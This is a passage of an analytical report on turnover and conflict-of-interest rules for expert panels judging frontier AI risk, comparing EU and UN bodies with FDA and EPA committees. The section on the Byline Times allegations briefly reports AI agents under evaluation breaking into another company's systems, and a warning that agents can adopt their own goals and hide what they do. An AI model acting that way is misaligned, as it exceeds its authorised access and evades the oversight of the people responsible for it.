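# Membership turnover and conflicts of interest on expert panels judging frontier AI risk

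## Expert panels on frontier AI risk and the rules for their members

The AI Act Scientific Panel is a group of 60 outside experts who advise the European Union on the risks of general-purpose AI models, which can carry out many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed them on 1 June 2026. They work with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act of 2024. Their tasks include warning the office of systemic risks, which are dangers from the most capable models that could cause large-scale harm to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Commission's press release on the appointments, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), also lists model classification and evaluation methods among the panel's subjects.

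The United Nations and a group of governments have set up comparable bodies for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Rules about who may sit on such a panel, and for how long, usually rest on the belief that experts judge better when they have no money or career at stake and do not serve indefinitely. No AI panel has existed long enough to show whether that is true, so this report relies partly on American panels on medicines and air pollution, which have long records.

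### What an advisory panel does

An advisory panel reads evidence and gives its opinion to a public body, which makes the decision and may disagree with the panel. In the EU that body is the Commission, acting through the AI Office. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission would gain the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026, with an evaluation unit of 36 staff. The EU's panel has well over one and a half times as many people, although they have jobs elsewhere. A regulator that small will probably rely on outside advice, so the quality of that advice matters.

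The AI Act also created a stakeholder body, the Advisory Forum, which has a different purpose from the Scientific Panel. The Commission appointed 174 members to it from universities, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, and the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* describes one as representing its commercial views and the other its non-commercial views. The commercial co-chair is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells an AI analytics platform. That job is a qualification for serving on the forum but would disqualify the co-chair from the Scientific Panel.

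A company's own safety committee may do technical work much like an outside panel's, but it is part of the company whose product is being judged. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a provider (the legal term for a body that develops a model or system and puts it on the market) to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the provider's management oversees the allocation of staff, money and computing power to the people who hold these responsibilities. The people who assess the model ultimately answer to the same management as the people who sell it. Outside panels exist largely to provide a judgment from people who are independent of that management.

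### The rules of the EU panel

The AI Act only outlines the rules for panel members (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 68*). The European Commission selects experts who are independent of any provider, and they may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" in their work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules.

Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission may renew any number of times. It may renew the chair and vice-chair in those posts only once. All 60 appointments run for the same 24 months instead of being staggered, so in mid-2028 the Commission could replace all, some or none of the members.

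The Commission must appoint at least one and at most three nationals of each EU country, and of each non-EU country in the European Economic Area, provided that suitable people apply. Nationals of these countries must fill four-fifths of the seats. Qualified applicants who do not get a seat go on a reserve list, which lasts as long as the panel's term. If a member leaves early, the Commission draws a replacement from the list for the rest of the term, or reopens applications if necessary, and it must aim to preserve the panel's expertise and its balance of countries and sexes. Strict conflict-of-interest rules are easier to apply when the list has many well-qualified people, because the Commission can readily replace an excluded member. If nobody else on the list has, say, tested models for dangerous biological knowledge, excluding a member who has done so could leave the panel without that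 expertise.

The central rule on ties bars members, during their term, from being employees of a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or having a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with a provider, so a ban on all contracts would disqualify almost every member. The qualifier avoids this, but it also leaves officials to decide which contracts count. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), which invited applications, states the bar without the qualifier and also applies it at the time of application.

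Earlier ties fall under disclosure instead. Someone who left an AI company a month before applying does not break the rule, but has to declare the job. The form asks about the previous five years:

- employment, consultancy and unpaid posts;
- seats on decision-making or scientific advisory bodies;
- research support, whether it went to the applicant or to the applicant's institution;
- expert testimony, and positions in which the applicant represented an interest or defended an opinion in the field.

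Applicants also list relevant patents and any current investment in a single company with an interest in the field if it exceeds €10,000 or carries at least 5% of the company's votes. They also report any interests of a spouse, child or parent that could seem to undermine the applicant's independence. Applicants therefore declare shares for review, but are not automatically banned from holding them.

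Commission officials review the answers on the form, and a "yes" does not automatically disqualify an applicant. If they find a conflict of interest, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as exclusion from certain meetings, from drafting or from a vote. These restrictions amount to recusal, where a member withdraws from one matter but stays on the panel. The Commission publishes the declarations for as long as members serve, but uses technical measures to keep them out of search results.

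The Commission may dismiss a member who no longer meets the conditions on independence or confidentiality. The call for applications adds a looser ground, that a member is no longer capable of contributing effectively. Neither document lists disagreement with the Commission as a ground for dismissal. However, they also set no test for renewal, so a member whom the Commission had no grounds to dismiss in spring 2028 might still not get a second term that summer. The regulation also makes the panel's secretariat responsible for identifying and managing conflicts of interest. The secretariat consists of the Commission's own research service and the AI Office, which also receives the panel's advice.

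### How the EU panel reaches a judgment

The panel's sixty members rarely write anything together. For a given task, the Commission may appoint one rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors, after consulting the chair. It must consider possible conflicts of interest when choosing them. These appointments are optional for ordinary tasks but compulsory when the AI Office agrees to lend the panel's help to a national market surveillance authority or decides to act on one of the panel's warnings. Members receive pay only as rapporteurs or contributors on work that the AI Office has requested.

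The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model, request changes or place the provider under heavier duties.

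An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to process it and may close it without acting. Because the threshold is based on all members rather than votes cast, a recusal has the same effect as a no vote. The rules of procedure may provide for a silence procedure, under which a proposal typically passes unless someone objects in time, and this could soften the effect. But on the plain wording of the regulation, recusing conflicted members makes an alert harder to issue, which is odd if the concern is that those members would favor a company.

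The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. The rapporteur makes the request, and at least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorize it. The AI Office again has two weeks to decide, and refuses if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read any documents that arrive.

Together, the two thresholds appear to make the small team very important. An alert based on confidential documents obtained this way would need at least 28 votes from members who had not seen them. Those members would be trusting three colleagues, so a conflict of interest among the three would matter far more than one among the other 57.

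According to the European Commission, most of the members work at universities, and the rest work at independent research groups, civil society organizations or bodies linked to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. By late November 2026, the panel had held only two regular meetings and one special one, and had contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

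### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and is less closely tied to any decision. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel writes one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, drawing on existing research, and can add shorter briefs. It does not approve models, and no regulator is waiting for its judgment. The United Nations' *FAQ* rules out any role in setting or enforcing rules.

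More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. The UN Secretary-General recommended a list of 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. All 40 serve the same term, which runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. No more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The resolution contains no rule on reappointment, but it allows the General Assembly to reconsider the panel's terms of reference at the session that opens in September 2027, before the members' terms end.

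Unlike the EU, the UN allows employees of AI companies to sit on its panel. It requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts when they are nominated, and to keep doing so once in office. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people who work at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, along with a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank and a co-founder of the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing. The members from the first four companies would have to give up those jobs to sit on the EU panel.

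The resolution does not require the disclosures to be published. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized this gap in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* when the first report came out without them. Part of the reason for the gap is that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, according to Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. They did not even decide how the panel would get its rules of procedure. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, member states set such rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest.

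The International AI Safety Report is older than both panels. Governments commissioned it at the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, and its first full edition appeared in January 2025. A team of researchers writes it, with advice from an expert panel nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. It reviews the science and leaves policy decisions to governments.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs that report, co-chairs the UN panel and is a member of the EU panel. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, but it makes agreement among the three bodies weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be.

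### The American committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may go on sale. When the evidence is hard to interpret, it can consult an advisory committee. The FDA has 50 committees and panels, and the director of the division reviewing a product usually decides whether to call one. At the meeting, the sponsor (the company whose product is under review) and FDA staff present their cases. The members then discuss the evidence in public and generally vote, often yes or no, on questions the agency has written, but the FDA makes the final decision.

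An FDA committee ordinarily has nine standing members. The FDA Commissioner or a delegate chooses them for terms of one to four years. Most committees also include two stakeholders, a consumer representative and an industry representative. The industry representative, who has the most obvious interest, does not vote on the drug committees. The FDA also invites temporary members to particular meetings when the standing members lack some expertise, so the group that votes on one drug may differ from the group that voted on the last one, even when nobody's term has ended.

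The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has two relevant advisory bodies. In 1978, Congress directed the agency to establish the Science Advisory Board (SAB) to advise on the scientific basis of its actions. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) Science Advisory Board (SAB)* (2025) explains that the agency must make its proposed standards and regulations available to the board for review but does not have to follow the board's advice. The board has about 45 members under its current charter (EPA, 2025). The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), which advises on the national limits for air pollutants, has seven. By law, one must be a physician, one must be from a state air pollution agency and at least one must be a member of the National Academy of Sciences (Federal Register, 2025).

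The EPA Administrator appoints the members of both bodies for two or three years at a time, and reappointment customarily used to bring their service to about six years. E&E News' *Influential EPA air advisory panel faces turnover* described two three-year terms as customary on CASAC. In 2018 the EPA announced second three-year terms for all eight SAB members whose first terms were ending, although the previous administration had chosen them. Members left a few at a time, so most of the board stayed the same from year to year.

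Michigan Public (2025) reported that the EPA dismissed the members of both the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee and the Science Advisory Board in January 2025. The agency filled the seats more than a year later. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* (2026) names a chair and six members, all serving a single term from 2026 to 2028. They include employees of the steelmaker Nucor and of Orion Engineered Carbons. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Science Advisory Board* (2026) lists a chair and 36 members, including employees of Dow, Chemours, Corteva and an ExxonMobil subsidiary. The EU's employment bar forbids the equivalent on its Scientific Panel, which would be a member currently employed by OpenAI or Google.

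Members of EPA panels work towards an agreed text, a letter or report to the Administrator, and can attach individual comments where they differ. Smaller groups may draft the SAB's advice, but the charter requires the full board to deliberate on it and approve it. An FDA vote, by contrast, produces a count and often a record of how each member voted. A consensus letter gives researchers much less to analyze, which helps explain why statistical work on members' ties has concentrated on the FDA.

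| Body | Members | Who appoints them | Length of service | Form of the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act Scientific Panel | 60 | European Commission | Two years, renewable without limit; all terms run together | Opinions and recommendations; majority vote of all members for a qualified alert |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | One shared three-year term; no rule on reappointment | Annual report |
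| International AI Safety Report | Writing team plus an advisory panel | Governments and international bodies nominate the advisory panel | Work proceeds edition by edition | Published review of the science |
| FDA drug committees | Usually 9 standing members, plus temporary ones | FDA Commissioner or a delegate | One to four years | Public discussion, generally with a vote |
| EPA Science Advisory Board | About 45 under the charter; 37 named in April 2026 | EPA Administrator | Two or three years; a second term was common | Consensus letter or report |
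| CASAC | 7 | EPA Administrator | Two or three years; two terms were customary; all current members share one two-year term | Consensus letter or report |

### The argument for restricting members

The remedies on offer range from publishing a member's shareholdings to replacing the member. As ways of getting better judgments, they all depend on the same argument, which has three premises:

1. Ties to companies, or long service, distort members' judgments.
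2. The distortion reaches the panel's advice and the agency's decision.
3. The remedy costs less in lost expertise than it gains.

If all three are true of a given panel, the remedy improves its decisions, but the argument fails if any one is false, even when the evidence for the other two is strong.

The first premise is a claim about cause, which is easy to confuse with correlation. Researchers who think frontier models are fairly safe may be more willing to work for the companies that build them. In that case, the company money would not have produced their favourable views, and giving it up would not change them. Long service is just as ambiguous, because a member in their sixth year may have grown too close to the agency or the industry, or may just have learned to spot a weak study. The distortion could also run in either direction, since a person whose career depends on AI being dangerous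 has something at stake too.

Suppose six of the EU panel's 60 members would vote against any alert, regardless of the evidence. An alert would then need votes from 31 of the other 54 members, or 57% of them, compared with 52% of members on an unbiased panel. The six would rarely change the result unless the vote was close. One of them could have a much larger effect on the three-person team with sole access to a company's documents, and vote counts would not reveal it. Even a badly skewed opinion does harm only if the agency acts on it, and the AI Office can close an alert or investigate without one. A finding that members with ties vote more often for the sponsor would therefore support the claim that ties bias votes, but leave open whether that bias does harm.

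The remedies differ on the third premise. Disclosure removes nobody, so a panel loses little expertise unless good candidates stay away to avoid disclosing. Exclusion can remove a great deal of expertise, because much of the experience of training the largest models is concentrated in a few companies. Term limits remove experienced members whether or not they have a conflict. The gain from removing a member is also uncertain, because the replacement may have a different tie or may owe the appointment to an official who wanted a different answer.

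Public trust is a separate reason for these rules. The EU regulation gives trust in the panel's work as a reason for publishing declarations of interest. A rule might well increase trust without changing the accuracy of the panel's judgments.

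## What counts as a conflict of interest

A panel member has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest risks distorting their judgment. The idea goes back to Dennis Thompson, who in 1993 separated a professional's primary interest, the purpose of the work, from secondary interests such as financial gain. *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden* quotes his definition of a conflict as a set of conditions in which judgment about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". A doctor's primary interest is the patient's welfare, and an AI panel member's is an accurate view of how dangerous a model is.

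The US Institute of Medicine later made the element of risk explicit. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* quotes its definition of a conflict as circumstances that "create a risk" of undue influence. The paper adds that a conflict can exist without biased behavior. This makes the definition usable, because the European Commission can find out whether a member owns shares even though it cannot know in advance whether the shares will sway them.

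A conflict is therefore different from bias. A large stake in a developer is a conflict even if the person holding it judges the developer's models fairly, and people may be badly biased without having any ties. Organizations often blur this distinction in their own rules. *A cross-sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* examined manuals for writing medical guidelines and found that only 19 of the 54 that dealt with disclosure defined a conflict. One of the definitions, from the AAFP, an American association of family doctors, describes conditions in which a secondary interest actually influences judgment unduly. Taken literally, this would prevent anyone from identifying a conflict until it had already done damage.

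Some financial ties also carry more risk than others. *Position statement on the role of healthcare professionals, patient organizations and industry* treats shares in a drug company as a great risk, because a good trial result can directly enrich the owner, and large advisory fees as a greater risk than small honoraria. A rule based only on whether a tie exists does not account for these differences.

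Public bodies differ in how they treat the appearance of partiality. The European Commission's declaration form counts an interest as a conflict if people could reasonably perceive it to compromise the applicant's independence. The FDA has a separate category for "appearance issues", described in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026). Members must report these issues to the agency and may need a waiver to take part, but federal ethics law does not require them to recuse themselves. At the UN, an early draft of the resolution on the AI panel (UN, 2025) encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. Another draft (UN, 2025) required disclosure but left out those three adjectives.

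The risk that an interest will bias a panelist's judgment can differ greatly from how compromised the panelist looks. A secret shareholding creates a serious risk that nobody else can see. A professor whose university took a developer's money for a different department may look compromised while having almost nothing at stake. Someone who cares mainly about accurate judgments should worry more about the secret shares, while someone who cares mainly about public trust may worry more about the professor.

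### Whether opinions and careers count

Nobody seriously disputes that money can be a secondary interest, but beliefs are more contentious. The family doctors' definition includes "intellectual interests", and *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* (2024) counts a person's own beliefs. If beliefs do count, almost everyone worth appointing to an AI panel has a conflict, because people who have studied AI risk for years have usually formed conclusions about it.

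Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, reject the broad definition. They begin with *McTear v Imperial Tobacco*, a Scottish lawsuit concerning a lifelong smoker. In 2005 the judge found for the company and considered its well-paid expert witnesses less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side. Bero and Grundy think the reverse is true, and point to substantial evidence that commercial sponsorship biases research at every stage. They argue that calling every interest a conflict makes it harder to decide what to do about the financial ones. They want tougher conflict-of-interest policies that go beyond disclosure, and a separate approach to other interests that aims at fair representation and accountability.

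There are other arguments against counting strong opinions as a conflict of interest. An expert who forms an opinion by studying the evidence is using the judgment the panel wants, so it is odd to treat the opinion as a threat to that judgment. Members also can't give up a belief on request, as they could sell shares or end a consultancy. And a company could use a ban on strong opinions to remove its best-informed critics from the panel.

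On the other side, *Understanding "interests"* (2025) finds growing evidence that non-financial conflicts cause problems too, although researchers have studied them less than financial ones. An earlier review of health journals by the same team found that many writers worried about conflicts arising from beliefs, careers and personal relationships. The best argument for counting non-financial interests is that Thompson's definition doesn't depend on money. A scientist whose reputation, staff and grants all rest on one prediction has a reason to resist evidence against it. A rule that covered only investments would apply to a professor with €11,000 of shares but not to a colleague whose institute would close if governments stopped worrying about AI.

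Both sides are partly right, because "intellectual interest" can mean either an opinion or whatever the expert stands to lose if that opinion is wrong. Suppose a frontier model turns out to be much safer than an expert predicted. If the expert can say so and carry on as before, they had a prior opinion and no conflict. If they would lose their funding or their job by saying so, they had a career stake, and *Conflict of interest in Health Technology Assessment decisions* explicitly includes professional advancement among secondary interests. The test is imperfect, since most people lose some standing when they are wrong in public, but it does sort the clear cases. The remedies also differ, since a panel can deal with opinions by appointing people who disagree with each other, whereas a career stake may call for disclosure or recusal.

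A secondary interest can also involve a government. When the UN General Assembly appointed its AI panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The bar on employment and contracts in Article 10 of the EU regulation would not apply to such a tie, because it covers only AI providers. The AI Act's ban on taking instructions and the declaration form both cover loyalty to a state, and the form also covers posts in governmental bodies.

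### Former employees who still hold shares

In 2023 the campaign group The Citizens raised this problem about the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce. Its *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* pointed out that one of the taskforce's advisers, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and said it was unclear whether he still had a financial interest in the company. This uncertainty is not evidence that he did. The answer matters because a former employee who has sold their whole stake may be left with only old friendships or grudges, while one who kept a large holding could lose a lot of money if regulators restrict the company's models.

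Article 10 largely treats the two alike, because it bars jobs and contracts with providers only during a member's term. Ordinary shares are probably not a contractual relationship in the intended sense, but unexercised stock options, or equity that the company can still cancel, might be. Officials would then have to decide whether the holding "could affect" the member's independence, and they would struggle to argue that one worth several years' salary could not.

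If the bar does not apply, the shares go on the declaration form, but its €10,000 threshold applies to each company separately. A member with €9,000 in each of five developers would hold €45,000 in the industry and have nothing to enter under financial interests. The European Commission's regulation also imposes a general duty to declare any interest that may compromise independence. That duty might cover such a portfolio, but the member would have to recognize the problem unprompted.

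The bar is also oddly broad, because it covers providers of any AI system. It appears to exclude an employee of a small firm that sells software for reading X-rays, even though that person has little to gain from the panel's view of a frontier model. Someone who left a frontier developer last month with a large shareholding has much more to gain and may still be eligible.

### Evaluators who depend on developers

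Some outside organizations test developers' models for dangerous abilities. A developer may pay such an organization for the work, give it free computing time, or let it use a model before release. Any of these gives the organization a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, and its staff share that reason even if the developer never pays them directly.

Article 10 covers the expert's own employment and contracts. If the expert's organization signed the agreement, the expert has no contract with the provider, and the bar does not seem to apply. But if the provider requires each expert to sign a confidentiality agreement, that is a contract, and whether it "could affect" independence should depend on its terms. A promise to keep trade secrets probably could not affect it, but a clause letting the provider approve what the expert publishes plainly could.

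The declaration form does better on this point. Its question about research support extends to the applicant's institution and expressly includes non-monetary help, which should cover computing time and model access. Fees for a commercial service are less clearly research support, because the organization has earned them. An applicant might reasonably leave them out when answering that question, although the form ends with a catch-all question about anything else that could seem to undermine independence.

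Access may well be the strongest of these ties. An evaluator who loses one paying client can look for another, but only the developer can provide its unreleased model. A threshold in euros would not detect this dependence. But the same access gives evaluators some of their expertise, because they learn what unreleased models can do by testing them.

Under the regulation, evaluation work can compromise an expert's independence even when a public body pays for it. If the Commission hires a panel member to evaluate a model, it must check whether the job could harm the member's independence in their current panel work. If it could, another member must take over that work.

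### Academics with company grants

A company grant usually goes to a university, which signs the agreement and pays the professor. The professor then has no contract with the company, so the bar again seems not to apply. A fellowship or consultancy that the professor signs personally is a contract, so whether it is acceptable depends on the qualifier. The risk probably depends less on who signed than on whether the professor could receive more funding. A professor whose grant is up for renewal next spring has much more reason to please the company than one whose grant ended four years ago.

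The professor still has to declare company support to their "research entity". If that term covers the whole university, many AI academics would have to answer yes, including people who received none of the money. If it covers only their research group, they could leave out a company's funding of the department that employs them.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission to avoid conflicted experts altogether. Its letter *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), sent almost two years before the appointments, said that AI companies had spent years capturing academia in order to influence regulators indirectly. The AI Act requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu), but ICCL considered management impossible in these circumstances. In March 2024 a drug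 company had won a case, *D&A Pharma*, against the Commission and the EU's medicines agency over objective impartiality, and ICCL warned that AI companies could overturn decisions in the same way.

The legal point is a good one, because a company can use a panel member's conflict to attack a decision even if the conflict never changed the advice. The letter is less convincing when it assures the Commission that finding enough impartial experts will not be difficult. It also quotes a US official's remark that truly neutral academic experts are increasingly rare, and the assurance is hard to believe if companies have captured academia as thoroughly as ICCL says.

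Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, took nearly the opposite view in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. He wrote that the best people in AI often have links to industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses. He considered this acceptable if enough members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. That might work when all 60 members vote, but it offers much less protection in the small team that reads a company's documents, because three people can easily all have the same kind of tie.

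### Ties that run through another organization

The best figures on indirect ties come from the FDA. Its drug committees have a consumer representative and usually a patient representative, who speaks for people affected by the disease. Direct payments from drug companies to these members are uncommon, but many of the members help run patient groups. Earlier studies found that 68% to 83% of such groups took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies.

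Kanter and Mankowitz examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022, which 98 patient representatives and 39 consumer representatives attended. They looked up each person's role in advocacy groups and medical research foundations, then searched those organizations' annual reports and websites for donors. They counted a role only if it was a leadership post or involved sustained participation, and only if the representative was active in the organization and a drug company donated to it in the same year as the meeting.

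About 89 meetings (38%) included at least one representative who was active in an organization with drug company funding. At about 25 meetings (11%), the organization had money from the sponsor itself. The rates varied greatly between committees. Consumer representatives with a tie to some drug company attended 89% of the nervous system committee's meetings, compared with 17% of meetings across all committees.

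These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers assumed that an organization had no drug company donors in any year for which they could not identify its donors. The figures count meetings, so they do not mean that 38% of representatives had ties. The study did not test whether the ties changed anyone's vote. It does show that a system designed to find payments to individuals can overlook a common kind of tie. The FDA's disclosure form covers these relationships under "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form and does not explicitly mention membership of an organization. Even when a representative names the organization at the meeting, the public has no official way to learn who funds it.

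The EU form has a similar gap, because researchers do not have to state what their donors own. A researcher might have a grant from a philanthropist with a large investment in an AI company. The bar would not apply, because the philanthropist is not a provider. The researcher would probably declare the grant as support from a body with an interest in the field, but readers would see the name of a foundation and have to find out about the investment themselves.

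How much such a tie matters depends on whether the donor wants the panel to favor the company, whether the researcher knows or guesses this, and whether the researcher cares enough about the next grant to act on it. A donor could invest in an AI company and pay for research on AI's dangers out of the same concern about the technology, and would then have no wish for a reassuring verdict.

### The Byline Times investigation of the UN panel

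The UN panel faced an allegation of this kind in September 2026. On 21 September, it published a brief about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Byline Times, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

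The UN's procedure assumes that some members will have conflicts, so that acknowledgment is not an admission of bias. According to Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), officials assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal. The public cannot easily judge how well this worked, because the UN published no individual declarations with the panel's first report in July. The report named the panel's funders, which Tucker and colleagues list as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. Tech Policy Press, which published Tucker and colleagues' criticism, disclosed that it had also received Omidyar money, which shows how far indirect ties can spread in a small field.

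The brief does not read like a favor to AI companies. The press release that accompanied it, the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that stopping the incident was no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents. It also warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. That criticism applies beyond OpenAI, so it would be an odd way to help Anthropic, and it counts against the suspicion that donors bought a lenient verdict. The members could still have had conflicts, because a conflict of interest depends on the risk of biased judgment, not on how the judgment turned out.

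### Experts known for warning of catastrophe

Critics of the UN panel have also objected to its outlook. Tucker and colleagues asked why its first report gave so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and so little to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They noted that this emphasis matched the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They objected that the panel had not explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers could not tell whether the ranking reflected the evidence or the panel's membership. They did not doubt those members' integrity. Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI left out the people who develop and train the models.

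Conflict-of-interest rules are a poor tool for problems like these. Experts who have warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe have opinions, as do those who have long called such warnings exaggerated. Excluding both groups would leave only people who had not studied the question or had not shared their conclusions. Tucker and colleagues instead asked the panel to publish its methods, present disagreements openly and balance its author teams. This is close to what Bero and Grundy recommend for non-financial interests.

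Article 10 does not bar an expert for their views. The declaration form's question about having "defended an opinion" covers only posts the applicant has held. The director of a campaign to pause AI development would have to answer yes, but a professor who had published the same arguments under their own name might not. This distinction makes more sense as a way to identify career stakes than strong opinions, because the director's job depends on the cause and the professor's probably does not.

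### Yoshua Bengio's overlapping roles

Bengio has publicly warned about AI risk and leads an organization that receives money to work on it. The United Nations lists him as co-president of the non-profit LawZero and founder of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In November 2026, Kahl used a procurement notice and ministers' answers in the House of Lords to examine how these positions interact with Bengio's work for governments.

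In April 2025 the British government announced that it would give Mila a £720,000 contract without competition. Its main reason was Mila's relationship with Bengio, who was chairing the International AI Safety Report. The report needed staff who answered to its chair, and Mila could employ them. Officials prepared the conflicts assessment that the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish it, or at least a summary, a minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that the assessment exists.

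The other case involves the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Bengio joined its advisory board in July 2025. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners and was supporting 60 projects. Bengio leads one of them at LawZero. The grant for that project is worth up to £697,756 over 21 months and goes to LawZero for staff costs and overheads rather than to Bengio personally.

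The government replied that the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". This answers the most obvious worry, that Bengio helped to choose his own project, but leaves open whether board members influenced the fund's priorities before anyone applied. The first call for applications and the names of the board were published on the same day, so members could have done so only if officials had consulted them beforehand. The House of Lords question also covered what interests board members declared and how the fund handled recusals, but the published answer addressed neither.

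Kahl did not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing and described these as questions for the institutions. His main concern was that each institution checks only its own decision, so the way an expert's roles interact may go unexamined. A procurement official can review a contract properly, and a grant panel an application, without either noticing that the same person advises the fund and leads a project it supports.

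By the test above, LawZero's funding gives Bengio a career stake as well as an opinion. If governments concluded that frontier AI was under control, they would have less reason to fund work like LawZero's. He may have founded LawZero because he was already worried, but the stake exists either way. It is indirect and fairly modest compared with shares in a developer. Article 10 would bar him over the British grant only if the body paying it counted as an AI provider. The grant would come under declared research support, and because some of the fund's money came from industry, a careful official might want to know which companies contributed.

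Kahl thinks it is unrealistic to expect a British department to audit appointments at the UN or in Brussels. He asks only that each institution consider an expert's other roles that are relevant to the work it is giving the expert.

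## Whether financial ties change votes: the FDA record

Most of the evidence on whether a financial tie changes an expert's judgment comes from the FDA's drug committees. Officials read out members' declared ties at the start of each meeting, so researchers can compare the votes of people with and without ties. The findings of the five main studies range from no measurable effect to a strong effect for members who had served on the sponsor's advisory board.

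All five studies could examine only people whom the FDA had allowed to vote. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that members disclose their finances on a form, which FDA staff check for conflicts. The agency can exclude a member who has a conflict, or grant a waiver if the committee needs that person's expertise. In the mid-2000s it automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, but could admit people with smaller holdings. The studies therefore compare members with no declared ties to members whose ties officials considered tolerable.

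### Ties to the sponsor and ties to its competitors

The earliest of the five studies came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA in 2001 for disclosing too little about its advisers' finances. For *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) read the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and counted every conflict that officials announced, noting where possible whether it involved the sponsor or a competitor. Members and temporary voters had a declared tie in 28% of their appearances. The FDA recused members in about 1% of cases.

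Lurie and colleagues analyzed votes from the 76 meetings that held a yes-or-no vote on a specific product, taking one question from each. Their main measure was the relative risk, here the proportion of members with ties who voted for the drug divided by the proportion of members without ties who did. It was 1.20 for ties to a competitor and 1.10 for ties to any affected company. If 60% of members without ties vote for a drug, a relative risk of 1.10 means that 66% of members with ties do. Both results were statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time.

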